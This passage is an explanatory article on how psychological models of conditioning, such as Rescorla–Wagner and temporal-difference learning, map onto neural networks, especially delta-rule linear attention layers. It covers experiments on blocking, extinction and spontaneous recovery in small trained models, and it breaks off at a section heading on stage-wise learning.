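# Models of learning from psychology and neuroscience applied to artificial neural networks

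## What is borrowed, and what it is applied to

Models of learning from psychology and neuroscience are equations or procedures that describe how an animal or a person changes with experience. Given a record of signals and what followed them, such a model calculates how strongly the learner now expects a particular outcome after a particular signal. Artificial neural networks, the computer programs behind today's language models, also change with experience. Researchers apply these models of learning to networks to describe what they do, predict how they will behave after particular training, and sometimes change that behaviour. Psychology and neuroscience were exchanging ideas with neural network research before language models existed, and the borrowing has gone in both directions.

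### Learning from prediction error

Much of the borrowed material comes from research on classical conditioning, in which a learner comes to treat one event as a sign of another. Sutton and Barto (1987) give a simple case in *A Temporal-Difference Model of Classical Conditioning*. A bell sounds, a puff of air hits a person's eye, and the person blinks. After several pairings, the person blinks at the bell alone. The bell is the cue, or conditioned stimulus, and the puff is the outcome, or unconditioned stimulus. The cue's associative strength, written V, is how strongly it predicts the outcome for this learner. The experimenter can't observe V directly, so they infer it by counting blinks.

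An obvious theory is that every pairing of cue and outcome adds some strength to the cue. By the end of the 1960s experiments had shown that this could not be the whole account. Leon Kamin found that animals learn little about a new cue if it always appears together with an old cue that already predicts the outcome. The effect is known as blocking, and it occurs even though the new cue and the outcome go together on every trial. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner (1972), in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning*, explained it by way of surprise. In a sentence of theirs that Barto and Sutton (1981), in *Goal Seeking Components for Adaptive Intelligence*, quote, "organisms only learn when events violate their expectations". Others had held similar views. What Rescorla and Wagner added was an exact equation:

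ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

ΔV is the change in a cue's strength on a trial where that cue is present. The constant α depends on the cue (a loud bell has a larger α than a faint one) and β depends on the outcome; their product acts as a learning rate. λ is the greatest strength the outcome can support, and it is zero on trials without the outcome. ΣV is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present. The bracketed term is therefore the prediction error, the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes. The strengths of absent cues do not change. In *RW1972*, a modern restatement of the mathematics, Navarro calls this error a "global error" because all the cues present share it. α stays fixed regardless of the learner's experience.

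Blocking follows from the arithmetic. With a learning rate αβ of 0.2 and a λ of 1, the error on the first trial with cue A alone is 1, and A gains 0.2. On the next trial the error is 0.8 and A gains 0.16, which brings it to 0.36. Each trial closes a fifth of the remaining gap, so after n trials V is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, and after ten trials it is 0.893. The experimenter then presents A together with a new cue, B, still with the outcome. B starts at zero, but the sum is already 0.893, so the error is only 0.107 and each cue gains about 0.021. Both cues keep gaining equally until the error is gone, so B ends with half of the 0.107, about 0.054, and A ends at 0.946. If A and B had been trained together from the start, each would have reached 0.5.

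This result depends on comparing the outcome with the summed strength of the cues. Older models, such as that of the psychologist Clark Hull, compared the outcome with the strength of one cue at a time. In such a model, B would have its own error, so it would reach 0.893 after ten trials whatever A had learned before, and would continue toward 1. Milin, Tucker and Divjak (2020), in *A learning perspective on the emergence of abstractions*, identify the move to total strength as Rescorla and Wagner's critical change.

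The same competition determines how much strength each cue gains when several precede the same outcome. Barto and Sutton simulated a unit that obeys the Rescorla–Wagner equation trial by trial. When cue A alone came before an outcome of size 0.4, and A and B together came before an outcome of size 0.6, A's strength settled at 0.4 and B's at 0.2. In another simulation, one cue came before every outcome and a second cue came before only three in four. The less reliable cue started with all the strength, but the more reliable one displaced it completely.

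Four more terms from conditioning recur in the work on networks. Overshadowing occurs when two new cues trained together each gain less strength than either would have gained alone, as happened to A and B in the comparison case above. Extinction is the loss of a learned response when the cue appears without its outcome. Spontaneous recovery is the return of an extinguished response after time has passed, without retraining. Savings is the faster relearning of something seemingly forgotten.

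The Rescorla–Wagner model covers the first two. In extinction, λ drops to zero, so the error turns negative, and ten trials without the outcome lower V for cue A from 0.893 to 0.096. But the model treats extinction as unlearning. Once V is back near zero, the equation does not distinguish an extinguished cue from a new one, so it does not predict that the response will return by itself or be relearned faster.

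### Prediction error over time

In the Rescorla–Wagner model a trial is a single event with no inside. The bell and the puff are simply both present, and the model makes no prediction about the interval between them, although that interval has a strong effect on conditioning. Sutton and Barto's answer was to let learning happen from moment to moment within the trial, with an error that compares one prediction with the next. This is the temporal-difference (TD) error:

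TD error = r + γV(next) − V(current)

Here r is the reward received on moving from the current state to the next, V(current) and V(next) are the values of those states (how much reward the learner predicts from each), and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The learner then changes the value of the current state by a fraction of the error.

Suppose a light comes on, followed by a tone, a click, and then food, which counts as a reward of 1. There are three steps: light to tone, tone to click, and click to food. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9 and the learning rate 0.2, and let all values start at zero.

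| Trial | Error, light to tone | Error, tone to click | Error, click to food | V(light) after trial | V(tone) after trial | V(click) after trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| After long training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 |

On the first trial only the click, which comes just before the food, gains any value. On the second trial the step from tone to click produces an error of 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.18, even though no food arrives at that step, because the click now has value. The tone gains value from this error, and on the third trial the light gains value from the tone in the same way. After long training none of the three steps produces an error any more. If the light comes on at unpredictable times, its arrival still produces an error of 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73.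 If the food fails to come, the last step gives an error of −1. Neuroscientists have compared this pattern with the firing of dopamine neurons.

In Sutton and Barto's own version, several cues can be present at once and their strengths add up, as in the Rescorla–Wagner model. Each cue also leaves a fading trace, so a cue that has already ended can still gain or lose strength. Sutton and Barto set γ to 0.95 in all their simulations. Milin, Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Keeping it simple* that without the term for future reward, the update reduces to the simpler rule.

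Timing also changes what happens to a blocked cue. In their 1981 report, Barto and Sutton simulated an earlier model of theirs, a forerunner of the TD model. They first blocked a cue in the usual way, then started it slightly before the cue that was blocking it. The blocked cue gained strength and completely replaced the other cue, which lost all of its strength. The Rescorla–Wagner model predicts no change, because it treats each trial as a whole and both phases had the same cues and outcome.

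### Two ways in which a neural network learns

A unit in an artificial neural network takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the products. Many units then pass the sum through a nonlinear function. Engineers arrange units in layers, and the units in layers between the input and the output are called hidden units. A language model is a very large network that takes in text and outputs a probability for each token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next.

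Such a network learns, in the ordinary sense, through weight training. A procedure called gradient descent measures the error in the network's output and moves every weight a small distance in the direction that reduces it. The simplest case is a single unit whose output is just the weighted sum of its inputs, Σwx. Let z be the output that the trainer wants. Half the squared error is ½(z − Σwx)², and its slope with respect to one weight w, on which the input is x, is −(z − Σwx)x. A step of size c against the slope changes that weight by

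Δw = c(z − Σwx)x

The delta rule changes each weight in proportion to its input times the error. If the input is 1 for a cue that is present and 0 for one that is absent, this is also the Rescorla–Wagner equation. In a network with hidden units, however, the error reaches a hidden unit's weights only after being multiplied by the weights between that unit and the output, so how fast one weight changes depends on the current size of others.

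Language models also adapt through in-context learning, in which the input changes the model's behaviour while its weights stay fixed. Suppose a user types a list in which the invented word "dax" always comes before "red" and another, "wug", always comes before "blue". If the user then types "dax" again, a capable model will give "red" a high probability as the next word. The association is gone if the user starts a new, empty context.

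A conditioning experiment on a language model can put the pairings in the training data or in the prompt. In training, each trial is an update of the weights, and anything like V could reside in the stored weights. In a prompt, each trial is a line of text, and anything like V could reside in the temporary activity that the text produces. The two methods also differ in what remains of past trials. A training example affects the network afterwards only through the change it made to the weights. This fits the Rescorla–Wagner model, in which a cue's current strength matters but the history behind it does not. In a prompt, the first trial is usually still in the text when the fiftieth arrives, and a standard language model can draw on it directly. Extinction trials therefore leave the earlier pairings available to the model. Linear attention, a family of layers that store the past in a fixed-size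 matrix, falls between these two cases.

Another difficulty is that an animal changes during a week of rest between sessions, while a network's stored weights stay the same when it is idle. Researchers testing for spontaneous recovery in a network must therefore first decide what counts as the passing of time. For all these reasons, a conditioning model that fits weight training well may fit in-context learning badly, or vice versa, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the other.

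### One equation, found twice

The engineers Widrow and Hoff (1960) published the delta rule in *Adaptive Switching Circuits* twelve years before Rescorla and Wagner's chapter, which is why it is often called the Widrow-Hoff rule. Another common name is the least mean square rule. Widrow and Hoff devised it for ADALINE ("adaptive linear element"), a machine that sorted patterns into classes and adjusted itself after each example. According to Milin, Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues, the delta rule was the first neurally inspired learning rule to succeed on practical problems, such as removing noise from telephone lines. They describe Rescorla and Wagner's later equation as an accidental rediscovery.

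In 1981 Sutton and Barto noticed that the Rescorla-Wagner and Widrow-Hoff equations were the same. Barto and Sutton print them one above the other with a short list of correspondences. A weight w is an associative strength V, the input x is 1 if the cue is present and 0 if it is not, and the target z is λ when the outcome occurs and 0 when it does not. The 1981 report calls the match "fortuitous", and they found it striking because the equations had been developed for such different purposes. Widrow and Hoff wanted a procedure for solving sets of linear equations, or for finding the closest least-squares fit when no exact solution exists. Rescorla and Wagner set out to describe competition between cues, which played no part in the engineers' theory.

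Six years later, the same two authors were less impressed by the match. Their 1987 paper calls the rules "nearly identical" but holds that this much agreement should surprise no one, since the psychological and engineering problems have similar requirements. Their later view seems better. As the derivation above shows, any system that adds up the contributions of several cues and reduces the squared error a little at a time will arrive at this rule, whatever the cues are and whatever does the adding. The shared equation is therefore good evidence that animals and ADALINE face a similar problem, but much weaker evidence that they have similar machinery.

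Temporal-difference (TD) learning was used in a computer program before researchers proposed that animals do something similar. Sutton (1988) traces its earliest well-known use to Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which used the difference between its evaluations of two successive positions to correct the earlier evaluation.

The original match also held only for a narrow class of networks. LibreTexts' *New Powers of Old Networks* describes two kinds available to early researchers. Networks with several layers were powerful but had to be wired by hand, while networks without hidden units were weaker but could be trained. Widrow and Hoff's delta rule belongs with the weaker kind. The networks of the 1980s, and all language models since, have many layers, all of them trained. The delta rule is still a component of these networks, but the whole network is not identical to the Rescorla–Wagner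 model.

### Four claims that are easily confused

When researchers report that a network learns as animals do, they may mean that both follow the same equation, that both show the same behaviour, that both use the same quantity internally, or that a theory of animal learning has correctly predicted something new about the network. Each claim needs its own kind of evidence, and in some known cases one holds while another fails.

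To prove that two systems obey the same equation, one matches their symbols, states the conditions, and checks the algebra. Experiments cannot add to such a proof, but its conditions can include important assumptions. Dawson (2008), in *Connectionism and Classical Conditioning*, examined the textbook claim that a perceptron, a trained network without hidden units, is equivalent to the Rescorla–Wagner model. He noticed that the existing proofs assumed a linear output, whereas real perceptrons pass the weighted sum through a nonlinear function. Dawson proved the equivalence for the nonlinear case as well, but when he simulated standard conditioning experiments, perceptrons and the Rescorla–Wagner model sometimes gave different results.

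One of Dawson's cases is overexpectation. An experimenter trains cue A alone until its strength is 1, does the same with cue B, and then presents the two together with the usual outcome. The Rescorla–Wagner model adds the strengths to get 2, which gives an error of −1, and lowers both strengths until each is 0.5. A perceptron whose output cannot exceed 1 responds to the two cues at or just below the target, so the error is zero or slightly positive and neither weight falls. Dawson attributes such discrepancies to a difference of level, because two systems can solve the same problem through different steps. He obtained overexpectation from a perceptron only after changing the function that turns the sum into a response.

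Experiments can show that two systems behave the same way, but this does not establish that they share an equation. For example, the forerunner model in the 1981 report shows the same blocking as the Rescorla–Wagner model, and with suitably simple timing, its change over a whole trial exactly equals that of the Rescorla–Wagner model. Within the trial, however, it follows a different rule, which is why it could let the earlier cue take over. Because several quite different learning rules produce blocking, finding it in a network does not show which of them the network follows. An experimenter who wants to single out one rule needs a condition in which the rules produce different behaviour.

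A stronger claim is that the same quantity drives learning inside both systems. In the 1981 model, this quantity is the change in the unit's output from one moment to the next. It equals the Rescorla–Wagner error at the instant the outcome begins, but it is also positive when a learned cue begins, where the Rescorla–Wagner model has no error. The TD model uses a third quantity, which counts the outcome for as long as it is present and not only when it starts or stops. All three models produce blocking, so data on blocking cannot show which of the three signals a given network contains. Finding out requires measuring inside the network, and preferably also altering the candidate signal to see whether learning changes with it.

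A successful new prediction is the most useful of the four, and the other three do not guarantee it. Sutton and Barto report that Kehoe, Schreurs and Graham confirmed a new prediction of the 1981 model, about blocking when cues come one after another. But the model was not right in general, and Sutton and Barto replaced it. John Moore and colleagues found that if the cue and a short outcome end together, which is a standard arrangement in conditioning experiments, the model gives the cue no positive strength at any interval.

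A borrowed model adds something new about a neural network only if it predicts something that the engineer had not already worked out from the training procedure. Experimenters do not know an animal's learning rule, so they learn something from a conditioning model that predicts blocking in animals. A network's training rule is known because an engineer wrote it. Anyone who knows that a single linear unit learns by the delta rule can work out that it will show blocking, without knowing the conditioning research of Kamin, Rescorla or Wagner.

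## When the equations are the same: linear attention and conditioning

Some language models also apply the delta rule while they read a prompt. A layer in such a model keeps a fixed-size memory of the text so far and uses a prediction error to correct it at each token. This correction has the form of the Rescorla–Wagner equation. The trained weights do not change, so this is in-context learning. The match between a conditioning model and a working part of a current language model is unusually close, and because it is algebraic, we can state exactly when it holds.

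### How a layer stores a text in a matrix

A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. An attention layer multiplies this vector by three trained matrices to get three new vectors, called the key, the value and the query. The key acts as a label, the value is the content filed under that label, and the query is the label to look up. Softmax attention, the usual kind, stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens. For a new token, the layer takes the dot product of the query with every stored key, which means multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results. The dot product is large when the query and key are similar. The layer then takes the exponential of each dot product, scales the results to sum to 1, and uses them as weights in an average of the stored values.

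This becomes expensive in a long text, because each new token requires a comparison with all the earlier ones. Linear attention leaves out the exponential. The output is then a plain sum over earlier tokens, each value multiplied by the similarity between its key k and the query q. With only multiplication and addition left, the layer can sum over the tokens first and bring in the query afterwards:

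output = qS, where S = Σkᵀv

Here kᵀv is a table of numbers in which the entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of the key times the j-th number of the value. The state S is the sum of these tables, and its size does not depend on the length of the text. Each token adds one table:

S(new) = S(old) + kᵀv

Many versions first pass the keys and queries through a fixed function, omitted here, that makes their entries positive.

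For example, the invented words "dax" and "wug" can have the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), and "red" and "blue" the values (1, 0) and (0, 1). After one pairing of "dax" with "red" and one of "wug" with "blue", the rows of S are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The query (1, 0) returns the first row, which is "red". A second pairing of "dax" with "red" makes that row (2, 0). If "dax" then appears with "blue", the row becomes (2, 1), and the same query returns a mixture of two parts red and one part blue.

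The layer has only counted how often each cue and outcome occurred together. Neuroscientists call this Hebbian learning, after Donald Hebb's idea that a connection between two neurons grows stronger when both are active together. *Neural Differential Equations for Learning to Program Neural Nets* (2022) also makes this link, stating that a purely additive, Hebb-style write with a learning rate of 1 gives the linear Transformer.

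### Writing the error instead of the value

Such a memory fills up. Keys of 128 numbers leave room for at most 128 keys that do not overlap at all, and once keys overlap, a query returns pieces of several values at once. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, pointed out this limit and replaced the additive write with one modelled on the delta rule. The resulting layer is known as DeltaNet. Before writing, it reads out what the state already returns for the new key, which is kS. It subtracts this from the new value and writes only the difference, scaled by a rate β that the layer calculates afresh for each token:

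S(new) = S(old) + βkᵀ(v − kS(old))

Suppose β is 1 and the row for "dax" is (1, 0), which stands for "red". Another pairing with "red" gives an error of zero, so the row doesn't change. A pairing with "blue" gives an error of (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), which turns the row into (0, 1), so the new colour replaces the old one instead of mixing with it. *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) similarly explains that DeltaNet's update depends on what its matrix already holds, while the additive layer's does not. According to the review *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025), DeltaNet has consistently outperformed the additive version in practice.

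The Rescorla–Wagner model has the same form as this equation when it is written for all cues at once. If x lists the intensities of the cues on a trial, with zero for an absent cue, and V lists their associative strengths, then the summed prediction is xV and the model becomes ΔV = αβxᵀ(λ − xV). Replacing x with k, V with S, λ with v, and the product αβ with the layer's single rate β gives the DeltaNet update. These correspondences, along with one for the test cue, come from *Understanding Transformers through the Lens of Pavlovian Conditioning* (Qiao, 2025), a preprint by the Meta researcher Mu Qiao that was later revised as *Attention as Conditioning*.

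| Conditioning | DeltaNet layer |
|---|---|
| Cues present on a trial | Key, k |
| Outcome, λ | Value, v |
| Associative strengths, V | State before the write, S |
| Summed prediction, ΣV | Readout for the key, kS |
| Prediction error | v − kS |
| Learning rate, αβ | β |
| Cue presented in a test | Query, q |
| Response in the test | qS |

The layer differs from an ordinary conditioning experiment in two ways. The value is a vector, so the layer runs a separate Rescorla–Wagner learner for each entry. The query also comes from a different trained matrix than the key, so the same token can produce one pattern when the layer stores it and another when it serves as a test. Qiao credits the match between the two equations to Sutton and Barto. The new part is matching key, value and query to cue, outcome and test.

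The 2025 version of the preprint made a looser comparison, presenting plain linear attention as Pavlovian conditioning in which a Hebbian rule forms the associations. But plain linear attention has no error term, so it cannot show blocking. That version also suggested that modern AI may owe its success to principles that evolution had optimised. The revision keeps the Rescorla–Wagner label for DeltaNet, classes plain linear attention among the "contiguity rules", and warns that a matching effect does not establish a shared mechanism. The results that follow are from the revision.

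### How much blocking the algebra requires

Qiao labels results D (derived) if they follow from the equations and M (measured) if they could have come out otherwise. The amount of blocking in an idealised DeltaNet layer is derived, and the derivation is short.

Let the learning rate be c, and pair cue A with the outcome p times. As in the earlier numerical example, the error shrinks by the same fraction on every trial, which leaves (1 − c)ᵖ, or ε for short. Cue B starts at zero if its key does not overlap with A's. Now present A and B together n times with the same outcome. If the key of the pair is the sum of the two keys, the first prediction is 1 − ε and the error is ε. Both cues gain cε, which lowers the error to ε(1 − 2c), and so on. Over the n trials, B gains

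cε[1 + (1 − 2c) + … + (1 − 2c)ⁿ⁻¹] = (ε/2)[1 − (1 − 2c)ⁿ]

In the control condition, the first phase trains an unrelated cue C instead of A. The second phase then starts with an error of 1, and B gains ½[1 − (1 − 2c)ⁿ]. The blocking index is 1 minus the ratio of B's strength in the blocked condition to its strength in the control condition, so 0 means no blocking and 1 means complete blocking. The terms containing n cancel, which leaves

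blocking index = 1 − ε = 1 − (1 − c)ᵖ

With a rate of 0.3 and eight first-phase trials, the index is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 0.942, and B ends at about 0.03 instead of 0.5. In the additive layer, B gains one unit per second-phase trial whatever happened to A, so the index is zero.

Qiao ran the equations at five learning rates from 0.1 to 0.5, and the index matched the formula to within one part in ten million. This shows that the program implements the equations correctly, but it is not evidence about trained networks.

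The derivation also depends on how the layer represents two cues presented together. In practice, DeltaNet layers rescale every key to length 1 to keep the updates stable. The key for A and B together is then their sum divided by √2, so A's training accounts for only 0.942/√2, or 0.666, of the outcome in the second phase, and the blocking index falls to 0.666 as well. Qiao measured 0.672 with randomly chosen cues that overlap slightly. Under this rescaling, the index cannot exceed 1/√2, about 0.71, however much first-phase training the layer receives.

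### Blocking in trained networks

Experiments are needed to tell whether a trained network shows the effect, because training also shapes the keys, queries, learning rates and output. Qiao trained small models only to recall random cue–outcome pairs from a context of 4 to 16 pairs, and tested them on conditioning experiments only after training. The models had one or two attention layers, with four attention heads (parallel copies of the attention operation) per layer and vectors of 128 numbers.

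Qiao measured blocking in two ways. The cosine readout measures the angle between the model's output for cue B and the direction of the outcome. The summation test presents B together with a cue G that has separately come to predict a different outcome, W. If A has blocked B, the output should lie near W; otherwise, it should mix both outcomes. The table compares these results, from one-layer models, with those from running each rule directly on chosen vectors.

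| Write rule | Counterpart in learning theory | Blocking, rule run directly | Blocking, trained, cosine | Blocking, trained, summation | Response lost in extinction, rule run directly | Response lost in extinction, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive (plain linear attention) | Hebbian learning | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.017 | 0% | 0% |
| Additive with decay (the RetNet layer) | Hebbian learning with forgetting | 0.000 | −0.001 | 0.040 | 18% | 1% |
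| Oja's rule | Hebbian learning with a limit on growth | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0% | 0% |
| Delta rule (DeltaNet) | Rescorla–Wagner model | 0.942 | 0.084 | 0.103 | 97% | 96% |
| PH-attention | Pearce–Hall model | 0.999 | 0.100 | 0.123 | 100% | 76% |
| Softmax attention | No exact counterpart | 0.000 | — | 0.014 | 50% | 99% |

PH-attention is a layer that Qiao built from a conditioning theory in which surprise changes how quickly a cue gains strength.

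The two layers with an error term scored higher than all the others on both measures of blocking. The prediction about which layers block therefore held after training, at least in single-layer models, but the effect was less than a tenth as large (0.084 compared with 0.942).

Part of the gap comes from using a cosine, which depends on a vector's direction and not its length, whereas associative strength is a length. If B's output points exactly toward the outcome, the cosine is 1 whether B's strength is 0.03 or 0.5. The cosine detects blocking only when the trace is so weak that other activity masks it. Qiao also trained the models with a cosine-based error, so training did not require the length of the output to be meaningful. The summation test avoids the problem, but it scores a mixture of two outcomes, so its 0.103 is not on the same scale as 0.942 either.

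The trained models also do not meet the conditions of the proof. They rescale their keys, which by itself lowers the predicted index to 0.67 at the same rate and number of trials. They also pass keys through a function that makes every entry positive. No two keys can then have a dot product of exactly zero, so some of what the model stores for A or C carries over to B. A very low learned rate is a less likely explanation. An index of 0.084 after eight trials would require a rate of about 0.011, but the cues in these models lost 96% of their response, which at that rate would take nearly 300 trials without the outcome. Qiao's experiments do not separate the other causes, so the size of blocking in a trained DeltaNet remains unexplained.

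The evidence from two-layer models is weaker. The summation effect was 0.109 for DeltaNet and 0.021 for the additive layer. The cosine index for DeltaNet averaged 0.101, but most of that average came from one of the three training runs. When cues were dense random vectors instead of separate sets of features, the cosine index in two-layer models was close to zero for every kind of layer. An experimenter who had run only this test would have wrongly concluded that DeltaNet does not show blocking.

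Qiao's test for overshadowing barely distinguishes additive layers from delta-rule layers. Qiao trained two cues together, one three times as intense as the other, and compared the final responses. The response to the stronger cue was 3.04 times the response to the weaker one under the additive rule and 3.12 times under the delta rule, and Qiao concludes that every linear layer reproduces overshadowing. But in an additive layer, each cue gains the same strength whether it is trained with another cue or alone, so the layer passes the test without the competition between cues that defines overshadowing.

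### Extinction without recovery

On an extinction trial the value is zero, so the additive layer writes the key times zero and its state does not change, however many trials there are. The delta rule writes the negative of its current prediction, which drives the response toward zero. A layer with decay loses part of every association at each step, regardless of which cue is present, and this is forgetting rather than extinction. These predictions follow from the equations alone. Among the trained linear layers the order was roughly as predicted, but PH-attention lost less of its response than DeltaNet, although by the equations it should have lost slightly more. Qiao offers no mechanism for this reversal.

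The softmax results show that a network can stop responding to an extinguished cue without containing the delta rule. When run directly, softmax attention loses 50% of the response, because it averages equal numbers of trials with and without the outcome. The trained softmax model lost 99%, more than DeltaNet, although it has no error-correcting write.

For a single layer, the equations rule out spontaneous recovery if the keys that arrive during the retention interval do not overlap with the extinguished cue's key. In that case, the response stays constant under the additive and delta rules and shrinks under decay. The proof does not cover overlapping keys, PH-attention or several layers working together, so Qiao tested trained models.

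The first test seemed to show recovery. In two-layer DeltaNet models, the response rose by 8.11% of its original size on average, and by 11.81% in one run. Two faults in the procedure could produce such a rise. First, these models' responses shift toward whatever outcome has appeared in the context, even for a new cue, so the test needs a new cue for comparison. Second, the longest intervals placed the test at sequence positions that never occurred in training, where the position vectors still had their random initial values. With both faults controlled for, the largest average rise in any of 20 settings (60 models in total) was 0.29%, in a one-layer softmax model. In two-layer DeltaNet models, the response fell by 0.44% with dense cues and 1.35% with separate features.

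Even with a control cue, the choice of statistic matters. Responses to both the extinguished cue and the unfamiliar one fell over the interval, but the response to the unfamiliar cue fell faster, so the difference between them rose by up to 26.5%. Someone who looked only at the difference could easily mistake this rise for recovery of the lost association.

Relearning gave a matching result. After extinction under the delta rule, one new pairing produced a response 1.06 times as large as the same pairing did for a new cue, so there were almost no savings (faster learning the second time). This result does not address savings in the stored weights of language models.

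### Responses to similar cues

A learner trained on one cue usually responds to similar ones, but less strongly the more they differ. In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed a general law that the probability of generalising falls exponentially with distance in a psychological space, where similar things lie close together. In attention layers, the shape of this decline depends on the type of attention. The response in linear attention is proportional to the dot product of query and key, so it falls linearly as similarity decreases. Softmax attention takes the exponential of the similarity before scaling.

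Qiao fitted a straight line and an exponential to the softmax responses at five levels of competition from other stored items. The exponential fitted better at four levels, and in the clearest case it explained 99.98% of the variance, against 74.4% for the line. At the fifth level, one item dominated the output and the response levelled off, so neither curve fitted well.

The good fit is expected because the softmax formula contains an exponential. The comparison with Shepard's law also depends on how distance is measured. For vectors of length 1, similarity equals 1 minus half the squared distance between them. An exponential in similarity is therefore a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve in ordinary distance, which is flat near the trained cue, whereas Shepard's curve is steepest there. The two agree only if psychological distance corresponds to the drop in similarity rather than to ordinary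 distance, and showing this would require evidence from people or animals.

### A layer built from Pearce–Hall theory

Conditioning theory suggested a new component in only one case, PH-attention. John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall proposed in 1980 that α, which the Rescorla–Wagner model holds constant for each cue, changes with experience. In their theory, a cue's associability, or how readily it enters into new learning, increases when the events that follow it have recently been surprising and decreases once they are predictable. A learner should therefore adjust quickly to a cue whose meaning keeps changing and slowly to one that has long been reliable.

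Qiao modified DeltaNet to keep a running record of surprise for each feature of the keys. This record raises or lowers the rate of each write, and a trained parameter, w, sets how strongly it does so. Training starts with w and a companion parameter both at zero, which makes the layer an ordinary DeltaNet.

The mechanism worked when Qiao ran it directly. Qiao gave one cue a new random outcome in each of 12 alternating blocks and kept another cue's outcome the same throughout, then paired both with the same new outcome from the same starting state. The layer updated the changeable cue 1.75 times as fast as the stable one. DeltaNet updated both equally, as did a comparison layer in which all cues shared one record of surprise.

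The advantage did not lead to better performance. Qiao designed a task to favour PH-attention. Half the cues in a context kept changing their outcomes and half were stable but noisy, so no single learning rate suited both. Over ten training runs, PH-attention scored 0.755, DeltaNet 0.759, and the layer with the shared record 0.756. The 95% interval for the difference between PH-attention and DeltaNet ran from −0.0099 to +0.0025, which rules out a benefit from PH-attention larger than about a quarter of a percentage point on this task.

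The layer could have used the mechanism, but training left w close to zero, at 0.022 on average. In the simpler recall task, w became slightly negative in every attention head, so surprising cues gained strength a little more slowly. This fits Nicholas Mackintosh's opposing theory from 1975, in which learners attend more to cues that predict better than competing cues. Qiao treats this only as a hypothesis, because the two tasks gave opposite signs and neither was designed to decide between the theories. Softmax attention, which has no associability, scored 0.805, higher than every linear layer.

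### Which language models have delta-rule layers

Qiao tested models with at most two layers on synthetic tasks in which each input token contained both the cue and its outcome. In ordinary text the cue and outcome are usually different tokens, but a layer takes the key and value from the same token's vector. Earlier layers therefore have to bring information about the cue to the outcome's position before a later layer can pair the two. What counts as a cue in a large model also depends on training, so an experimenter can't identify it from the words in the prompt alone.

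Several language models released in 2025 and 2026 contain delta-rule layers, and most of them use Gated DeltaNet or a relative of it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, describes this kind of layer as writing the prediction error instead of the raw value, with a gate that makes the state fade, keys rescaled to length 1, and a state of 128 by 128 numbers. Because of the gate, every association can fade at every token, whereas in the Rescorla–Wagner model the strength of an absent cue stays the same. The layer matches the Rescorla–Wagner model exactly only when the gate is fully open, and otherwise combines that model's learning rule with forgetting.

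Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, from 2025, has three Gated DeltaNet layers for each standard attention layer, according to *Qwen3-Next employs hybrid attention for long context inputs*. Its successor, Qwen3.5, keeps the ratio. The model card for the version with 397 billion parameters lists 60 layers, 45 with Gated DeltaNet and 15 with full attention. At Moonshot AI, Zhang, You and colleagues (2025) introduced Kimi Delta Attention in *Kimi Linear*. It extends Gated DeltaNet with finer control over what fades from memory. In July 2026 the company announced Kimi K3, a much larger model built on this layer, with 2.8 trillion parameters (Kimi, 2026). Three of every four attention layers in K3 use Kimi Delta Attention, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Yandex also combines Kimi Delta Attention with full attention in the model described in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*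 (2026).

Not all linear attention has an error term. *SpectralShift* (2026) lists MiniMax-01 and Nemotron-H beside Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear as models that use linear attention. But MiniMax-01 uses Lightning Attention and Nemotron-H uses Mamba-2, and both layers add new values to a fading state without first subtracting a prediction. These layers are closer to Hebbian learning with forgetting, which does not produce blocking. Newer designs may also move away from the Rescorla–Wagner model. NVIDIA's *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) separates erasing from writing. If the two can have different strengths, the old prediction and the new value no longer combine into a single error.

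All the delta-rule models named here also contain full (softmax) attention layers, for which the identity does not hold. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026), a study of such hybrid models, found that the linear attention layers helped to build the query and the softmax layers did the retrieval. When a hybrid model recalls from its prompt which outcome followed a cue, the lookup may therefore take place in a layer that does not follow the Rescorla–Wagner rule. Conditioning theory might then fail to predict the whole model's behaviour, and conditioning experiments on the whole model would reveal little about its delta-rule layers.

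### A network designed to reproduce conditioning

Schlag and colleagues wanted a better memory for sequences, and the rule they chose also produces blocking. In *Stimulus-to-stimulus learning in RNNs with cortical inductive biases*, Vafidis and Rangel (2024) started from the animal experiments instead. They built a recurrent network, in which units feed back into each other, to explain how cortical neurons could come to respond to a cue exactly as they respond to its outcome.

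Each model neuron has two compartments, based on a common type of cell in the cortex. The outcome drives the cell body, and the cue reaches the dendrite, a branch that receives signals from other neurons. A connection to the dendrite changes in proportion to its input times the difference between the cell's actual firing rate and the rate the dendrite alone predicts. This is again an error-correcting rule, though each neuron has its own error. A separate surprise signal controls the learning rate, which is high when the outcome is unexpected and falls as the network learns to predict it.

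The network learned 16 cue–outcome pairs in 500 trials, about 32 per pair. It reproduced blocking, overshadowing, extinction and overexpectation. It also relearned lost associations faster than it learned new ones, an effect that Qiao's delta rule barely showed. Hebbian rules failed to learn general associations between patterns in the same setting. Vafidis and Rangel chose the architecture to account for conditioning, so its success shows that the proposed mechanism is sufficient, but is weak evidence about networks designed for other purposes. The network also stores its associations in connection weights that persist across trials, whereas a DeltaNet layer starts each new context with an empty state.

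## What the mathematics of training predicts about stages and competing cues

The Rescorla–Wagner equation can match a DeltaNet layer's update exactly, but it does not hold exactly for weight training in a network with hidden units. This is because how fast each weight changes in such a network depends on the size of other weights. The simplest network of this kind is linear, and its learning equations can be solved exactly.

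### Why a second layer produces stages

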